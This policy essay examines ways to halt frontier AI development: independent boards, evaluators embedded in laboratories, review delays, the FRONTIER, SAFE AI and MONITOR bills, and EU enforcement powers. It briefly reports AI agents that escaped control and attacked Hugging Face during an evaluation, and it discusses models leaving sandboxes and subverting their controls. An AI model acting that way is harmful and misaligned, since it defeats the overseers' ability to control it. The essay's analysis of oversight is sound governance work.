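| Body | Members | What follows if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | Civilian-led, with four physicists advising from outside | The President may ignore it |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities | Up to five experts in nuclear safety | The Department of Energy must respond, but may refuse |
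| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five commissioners, with no level of expertise set by its founding act | Its rules and rulings bind plant operators |
| Proposed AGI board | Civilian-led technical experts | The project may not proceed |

Hastings-Woodhouse in effect combines the membership of the second body with the powers of the third. The President nominates the members of both bodies, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates.

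A simple majority would decide reversible matters, such as a new testing method or a change to reporting requirements. Votes at the checkpoints and votes to restart training would need a supermajority. On a five-member board with the three-per-party limit, a four-vote threshold would require at least one vote for a new model to come from outside the largest party. But three members of one party could weaken the reporting requirements on their own, and the board relies on those reports when it votes on a model. Loosening the requirements should therefore also take a supermajority.

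Finding qualified board members would be harder than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites informal polling at a leading machine learning conference, where many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they perceived the risk. She would look for people who understand the dangers at independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and among specialists who test defence technology. Opponents could object that such a board had made up its mind before seeing any evidence. Including defence testers would help answer this objection, since they know how to examine a safety case and may have no public position on AGI.

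The board would judge only technical safety, because Hastings-Woodhouse does not want a handful of people to decide what the United States does with AGI. The board could halt a training run, but other officials would decide whether to negotiate with a rival state afterwards. She concedes that the line between technical and political questions is blurred. The board could test whether a forecasting model makes things up, but it could not test how an adversary would react to the United States having the model.

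Two groups within the project could keep the board from relying on the team that wants its approval. Internal auditors might work under a special inspector general, who would have legal power to demand information, and a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. In 1983 the National Research Council advised federal agencies to distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but not to assign these jobs to separate staffs, who might then stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway, because pressure to beat an adversary could distort the estimates, and would have the two staffs meet frequently.

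Her plan for the board covers how members are appointed but not who could dismiss them. If the President could dismiss them at will, members would risk losing their posts whenever they voted against a project the President wanted finished.

### A supervisor inside a private laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent team inside each frontier laboratory. The team would have the same access as an employee and the power to stop certain actions, such as very large training runs, named in a short published list. One person would hold that power. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them.

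All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund administered by a new independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20% of that body's budget. It would therefore need at least five contributors, and would lose at most a fifth of its income if one left.

A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the laboratory's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The proposal doesn't set these limits, but even two days per step would total six, far too slow if agents are already attacking another company. The contract would therefore need a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal, and the contract would require every override to be published with a name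 and a reason.

The independent body is the weakest part of this design. The outline gives it five to seven members, with one seat for AI safety research and others for fields such as public health, law and institutional investment. They would read laboratories' public answers about who holds control, and would not evaluate models. Yet the same body would decide whether to extend an emergency stop. A member chosen for her knowledge of pension funds might have to vote on whether a training run is safe. The body would need its own technical staff, or the contract would have to send such disputes to a separate expert panel.

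A laboratory can start without any of this by publishing what Rosenbacke and colleagues call a governance map, which lists who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. The power to stop the work needs a contract, because someone outside the company has to hold that power.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for similar oversight, but without the power to stop work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an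 employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would be permanent. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge.

Such access would fill a gap, because until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

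Bank supervisors have much more power than the evaluators Amodei compared to them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, quotes the banking scholar Julie Andersen Hill as saying that examiners inside a large US bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also picks them, limits what they see and may ignore their conclusions, Hill said, they look much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision by putting a risk on record before release.

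Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese editor 春夏冬, reported that the team had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic had a veto under the earlier terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing from that review.

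Anthropic soon used its right to redact. It removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on hidden evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

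METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this finding on 5 November, almost four months later. An evaluator with the power to stop the work would have needed to reach that view in July.

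OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length as six weeks.
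- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

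Under the publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team rushed a safety test. Apollo may publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

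None of the published arrangements at either company gives an evaluator the power to stop work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, along with limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A supervisor's stop would hold up only one run or release at one company, so he could accept it without changing that view.

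### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor with the power to stop a project would still be of little use if each model became obsolete before anyone had finished examining it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want every laboratory to publish two figures for each model generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was set in advance. The review would cover the model's current abilities, any tasks people should stop trusting it to do, and any behaviour that nobody has yet explained.

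The term "review debt" describes what builds up when a laboratory trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents of the last one. If a laboratory finishes a model every three months, starts the next one immediately, and has one review team that needs four months per model, the reviews fall another month behind with each model.

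| Model | Ready | Review finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Third | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |

If building takes *B* months and checking takes a longer time *C*, the delay for the *n*th model is *C* + (*n* − 1)(*C* − *B*). A second team working in parallel would hold the delay at four months here, but the laboratory would still finish each new model before anyone had finished checking the previous one. Extending the building time to five months would only partly solve this. Checking would then be faster than building, but every training run would still begin before the previous model had been checked.

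The ratio between the two figures can therefore mislead. A long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the ratio does not measure safety. They treat the comparison as a warning sign and rely on a separate rule, published in advance, that sets out what reviewers must complete before the next step. For instance, a laboratory might promise not to start a large training run until reviewers have explained every case in which the previous model left its sandbox. The laboratory could publish such a rule on its own, but it would be bound to stop only if the rule were part of a contract.

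They expect laboratories to manipulate the figures as soon as those figures matter, by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it omits awkward questions. The supervisor would therefore time both the building and the review, time each stage of building separately, and keep the raw logs.

### Tests of independence

At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on this example and want a supervisor to have the same technical, managerial and financial independence. Well-known failures elsewhere suggest that all three kinds are needed.

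The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lacked financial independence from the energy company Enron, which paid it millions. Andersen could have refused to sign Enron's accounts, but that would have put a valuable client at risk. It signed, and neither firm survived the scandal. An AI evaluator that depends on a laboratory for its fees or computing power has the same problem. Funding the evaluator from a pooled fund removes most of it, though the evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole.

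The main weakness in the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX was technical, because the US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator's legal power to refuse an aircraft helps little if the manufacturer produces the evidence that would justify a refusal. An AI supervisor who only read a laboratory's own test results would have the same problem, so the supervisor's team has to be able to run its own tests.

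Credit Suisse is a harder case, because its supervisor, the Swiss public authority FINMA, had broad powers. FINMA had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them. FINMA said afterwards that it also needed stronger tools. Both may be right, since a supervisor has good reason to hesitate over a measure that could itself destroy the bank. Pausing a training run for a day does far less damage than closing a bank, so an AI supervisor should find it easier to act early. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, so that there would be evidence of years of hesitation.

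Bank supervision offers a precedent for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislation later took over this role. But a bank needed the clearing house to do business with other banks, and an AI laboratory doesn't need its rivals in the same way.

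### Objections to an outside stop

Critics doubt that people so close to the industry can police it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

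Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reducing capture through fixed terms, declared interests, and a waiting period before anyone moves between jobs at the supervisor and a laboratory. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules address financial and job ties better than friendships. Excluding everyone with friends at a laboratory might leave nobody able to do the work, and METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public. Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer, and no disclosure rule would solve that problem.

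A supervisor would also depend on the laboratory for access and for help understanding what it sees. Even a fully independent expert would lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that outsiders can develop those methods. Anthropic's redactions make this harder. Until such methods exist, a supervisor should base decisions to halt work on observable events, such as a sandbox breach or an unfinished review.

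Contracts are weakest when the stakes are highest, because a laboratory ordered to stop years of work could withdraw from the agreement, restructure, or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the contract specify what happens then, and that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. Those conditions could put heavy pressure on a company that rents its computing power, but much less on Google, which owns data centres. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract will bind only willing laboratories, and that lasting oversight will require licensing by statute.

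Supervision could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest scaling the rules to a developer's capabilities and sharing supervisory services among smaller firms, but they expect these measures to only reduce the largest companies' advantage.

Finally, someone has to oversee the supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one". Their independent body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part. Only a majority of their colleagues could remove its members, which protects them from the laboratories but also means that nobody else outside the body could dismiss them. A board created by statute would answer to Congress, which could question its members and change its powers. In a classified project, though,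 the public might never learn that the board had failed to use its powers.

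## Government power to order a halt

A contract binds only a company that signs it, so stopping one that refuses supervision requires a government. Governments already halt dangerous work in other industries through several legal routes, which differ in who has to prove the case and what the company may do while a decision is pending.

| Legal form | Who has to prove the case | How fast it stops work | Main weakness |
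|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required in advance | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough | Immediately, since nothing may proceed without approval | The agency needs enough staff to review every application |
| Emergency order | The agency, often on preliminary evidence | Within hours or days of a decision | An official has to be willing to sign it |
| Withdrawal or recall | Usually the agency | Weeks or months if the company disputes it | The product is already in use, and copies of published weights stay in circulation |
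| Court injunction | The government, before a judge | Days for a temporary order, months for a full hearing | A judge must weigh technical evidence quickly |
| Export controls or procurement | In practice the company, which must seek permission or challenge the decision | Immediately | The reasons may be secret, and the law had another purpose |

A licence gives the public the most protection on paper, because a model stays blocked until the regulator approves it. Many schemes weaken this protection by setting a deadline for the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which a federal evaluator must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator runs out of time. If an agency has three teams and each review takes a team four weeks, it can finish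 39 reviews a year. If developers submit 60 models that year, the other 21 must wait under a strict licence but can go on sale untested under a scheme with a deadline.

Emergency orders can take effect very quickly once somebody decides to use them. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order on 13 March 2019, three days after the model's second crash but more than four months after its first.

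An injunction leaves the decision to a judge, who has no stake in the launch or the agency's reputation. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes an earlier version of a House bill that took this route. If a private verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. The verifier would have to convince an attorney general, who would then have to convince a judge.

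### What Washington did in 2026

The Trump administration began the year opposed to most AI regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces that position through an action plan in July 2025, an executive order in December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software, and the White House started work on a new order.

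In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers of "covered frontier models" to give government agencies and selected companies access 30 days before release, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He had rejected an earlier version with a 90-day period hours before a planned signing in May because he feared losing the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period let companies comply without delaying their launches.

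Companies may refuse to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency measures a model's hacking abilities with a classified test and decides which models the order covers. It need not tell the developer the result.

The order also stated that it created no mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to both. The usual basis for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a service from everyone. The act also exempts most decisions made under it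 from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court, so a company has little chance to make the government prove its case.

OpenAI launched next, previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said publicly that officials had asked for this instead of a general release. The restriction ended after 12 days, on 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Anthropic released a newer Fable model in November, so the June controls did not permanently keep that line of models off the market.

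*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. It points out that the administration sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and approves the release date. In early August the administration reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The think tank treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer.

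The GPT-5.6 launch supports this argument best, because OpenAI wanted a general release, held back at the government's request and went ahead only after officials agreed. OpenAI could have refused, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it with export controls. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce act against its main rival, so officials didn't need to make an explicit threat. Under a real licensing statute, OpenAI would have known what it had to prove, and any refusal would have come with reasons that a court could examine.

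The government has also used its power as a customer. Since February the Defense Department has been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two have fought over it in federal court. The designation can cost a company far more than one contract if other government suppliers drop its products. It does not directly stop anyone from training a model, so it is a harsh and poorly targeted safety measure.

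The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the President.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, shows how this power could be written into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and the revision still lets the government block dangerous models. The July text sets out the procedure step by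 step.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model helps someone to develop or release a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
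- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce halt all or part of a model's development, internal use, or release. Many company policies leave out the internal stages. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The order also applies to modified versions of the model, so a company could not evade it by fine-tuning the weights and renaming the result. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

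The Secretary can start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment exists. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The timetable below assumes the developer contests the order as late as the bill allows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect |
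| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to rule on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information he relied on. But he may appoint the hearing officer himself. Courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until there is a final one, so a developer could wait six weeks before a judge considers the facts. After that, the federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court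 suspends it.

The timetable could let a dangerous project restart because the Secretary missed a deadline. He can't issue a final order until he has ruled on the developer's request for a hearing. If he misses his own deadline, the provisional order still lapses on day 45, and he can't issue another without materially different facts. It would be safer to let the order continue for a few days past a missed deadline and to let the developer go straight to court in the meantime.

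Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. At the illustrative pause cost of $2 million an hour used earlier, obeying would cost $48 million a day, so a company facing a single violation each day could find it cheaper to pay the fine. The criminal penalty should deter more, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, would face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A court could also order the company to comply without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

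On the same invented figures, stopping a large training run for 45 days would cost about $2.2 billion, which is worthwhile if the stop has at least a 22% chance of averting a $10 billion loss. A 134-day stop would need about a 64% chance. If the loss were $1 billion, the bill's minimum, even a 45-day stop would cost more than it saved, counting only money. The Secretary would then do better to restrict one use of the model, such as letting agents run code on the open internet, which the bill allows.

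*Congress moves at tech pace* calls FRONTIER a "visibility bill at heart", though one that now includes a strong power to intervene in very large events. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by agents outside anyone's control, which is a kind of event the bill lists. But a Secretary could have stopped the evaluation only by finding an impending risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That finding would have been very hard to justify on 27 June, when on-call staff at OpenAI had only a security alert and an unauthorised message board as evidence.

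The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any action taken on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Whether this would have prevented the June controls on Fable and Mythos depends on the government's stated reason. An administration could avoid the procedure by citing a concern, perhaps a sincere one, about foreigners acquiring advanced technology.

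### The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals

Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law, but all would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

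| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | A model that meets federal safety standards | The regulator's approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| How the government stops a model | The Commerce Secretary can block its release, or halt it in an emergency | The regulator withholds approval | The government can block it if it is dangerous |

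MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration already does, and a company might well prefer the formal version because it would at least know which official to apply to. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued in September that Congress's failure to regulate social media showed what happens when technology companies police themselves. He also favoured independent monitors inside AI companies.

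The SAFE AI draft would apply earlier in development, with evaluators testing models before internal deployment as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a set level of human oversight over AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule applies even while everything appears to be going well, so it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a disaster in time.

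Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That sounds broader than FRONTIER's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would be easier to apply to an agent that has just escaped its sandbox, but it would also give a hostile Secretary more discretion. The sponsors promise due process for developers and civil penalties for violations.

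Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra about three months after previewing GPT-5.6. For the first 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model but would have few of the embedded evaluators who are supposed to tell him when to do so.

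The three December proposals also differ from earlier ones in that they don't override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a September Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. A state that keeps its powers can act to halt work when the federal government won't. But a developer may then face several regulators with different ideas of what counts as dangerous.

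### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been offering Congress its own draft bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

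These thresholds are nearly the same as FRONTIER's, and Politico traced their language to California's existing law, though they attracted most of the headlines, including the one on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The two bills differ in procedure. FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, and the model could stay in use until the judge ruled.

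*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case against the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks a dangerous model would probably be harder to block than under current law.

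The evaluators would be weaker too. They would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects such firms to compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Commerce could not set standards for them later, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

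Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted openly since June. The company also had reason to distrust an official who could act alone, since Commerce had removed two of its models from public use that month and the Defense Department was fighting it in court. A judge who doesn't have to defer to the government is good protection against a vindictive Secretary. Hashim acknowledges this motive, and considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

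The critics are right, though, that the halt should come before court review. A court can still protect a company from abuse by reviewing a halt a few days after it begins, but it can't undo an attack that happened while it was considering the case. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

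### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a halt power in law. The AI Act makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for safety measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

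The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission must first let the provider respond to its preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel the fine or change its amount.

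The Commission bears most of the burden of proof, but it can require documents and access to a model to meet that burden, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It may also begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This dialogue suits a dispute about weak safeguards. The AI Act sets no timetable for Article 93 like FRONTIER's 45 and 90 days, so a halt could come quickly or take a very long time.

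The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have used them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The powers are also limited inside a laboratory, because the act largely excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model must be on the market before it can be recalled. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The Commission could have asked questions about released models with the same faults, but it would have had much weaker grounds for stopping the evaluation itself.

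### Who answers when a regulator does nothing

All of these powers depend on an official deciding to use them, and US law makes it hard to hold that official to account for failing to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the federal drug regulator to act against the unapproved use of the drugs, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has told the agency when it must act. Victims usually can't recover damages either, because the federal government has kept its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement.

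EU law is only slightly stricter. Member states and EU institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act when the treaties require it to, but a private person can generally do so only over a measure that would have concerned them directly. Article 93 provides only that the Commission "may" intervene, so there is little basis for such a suit.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an order, but has no deadline for considering the referral and no duty to explain inaction. By contrast, a developer who applies to have an order lifted is entitled to a written answer within 14 days.

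Congress might not learn that the Secretary had turned down a referral, because the bill requires his twice-yearly reports to cover each order he issued, renewed or rescinded, but does not list rejected referrals. One added sentence could fix much of this by requiring him to sign a decision within, say, 48 hours of a referral and send Congress a copy. He could still let the work continue, but he would have to sign that decision, and if he failed to decide, a court could at least order him to make one.

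Without a duty of this kind, officials who license models will tend to be slow to approve them, and officials with emergency powers will tend to be slow to halt them. An official who signs a license will be blamed if the model does harm, so she has a reason to delay and ask for more tests. If an official uses an emergency power to stop a model, the company loses money, complains loudly and goes to court. If she leaves the model alone and nothing happens, nobody remembers that she was warned.

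Secrecy makes both kinds of official harder to judge. The NSA's assessments under the June order were classified, so if the agency underestimated a model's hacking ability, the developer and the public might never learn of the error. A congressional committee with staff who hold security clearances could review such assessments and ask who had read each one.

### Arbitrary halts and work moved abroad

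People who fear that a government will be too slow want one official to have broad discretion. Others want rules, hearings and judges because they fear that the government will be unfair. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of such unfairness. An administration could secretly grant one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. Outsiders cannot rule out such cases when the framework is secret.

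Making a halt easy to start but hard to prolong reduces the conflict between speed and fairness. FRONTIER's provisional order follows that pattern, although 45 days is a long time to bar judicial review. A court could hold a first hearing within a week, partly in private if the evidence is classified, while the order stays in force. Publishing provisional orders would also help. The July text requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, so the public might not hear of a halt that lasted the full 45 days and then lapsed.

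The risk that companies will relocate is a more serious objection to permanent rules than to emergency ones. A company won't move thousands of staff and several data centres to escape a 45-day order, because the move would take longer than the halt. It might move to escape a licensing system that it expected to refuse its models for years. FRONTIER's orders bind a developer's affiliates and successors, so a developer could not lawfully avoid an order by handing the work to a foreign subsidiary. Enforcement would still depend on the company having money or executives within reach of an American court.

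No American order would bind the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Trump gave the race with China as his reason for rejecting the 90-day review. A review period does slow American developers against foreign rivals, but being first to have a model that could kill 50 people or escape its developer is a doubtful advantage. Export controls could play a narrower part here than they did in June. If the Secretary halted a training run, a control on the partly trained model's weights would make it harder to finish the run overseas. That use is much closer to what Congress intended in 2018 than taking a chatbot away from American users.

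## Legal duties that make individuals answer for inaction

Under the July FRONTIER bill, an executive who wilfully defied a halt order could go to prison for ten years. It is much harder to punish a manager who reads a warning and lets the work continue when nobody has ordered her to stop, because she has only failed to act. She could still be liable under several kinds of law, although legislators and judges developed them for food warehouses, banks and factories.

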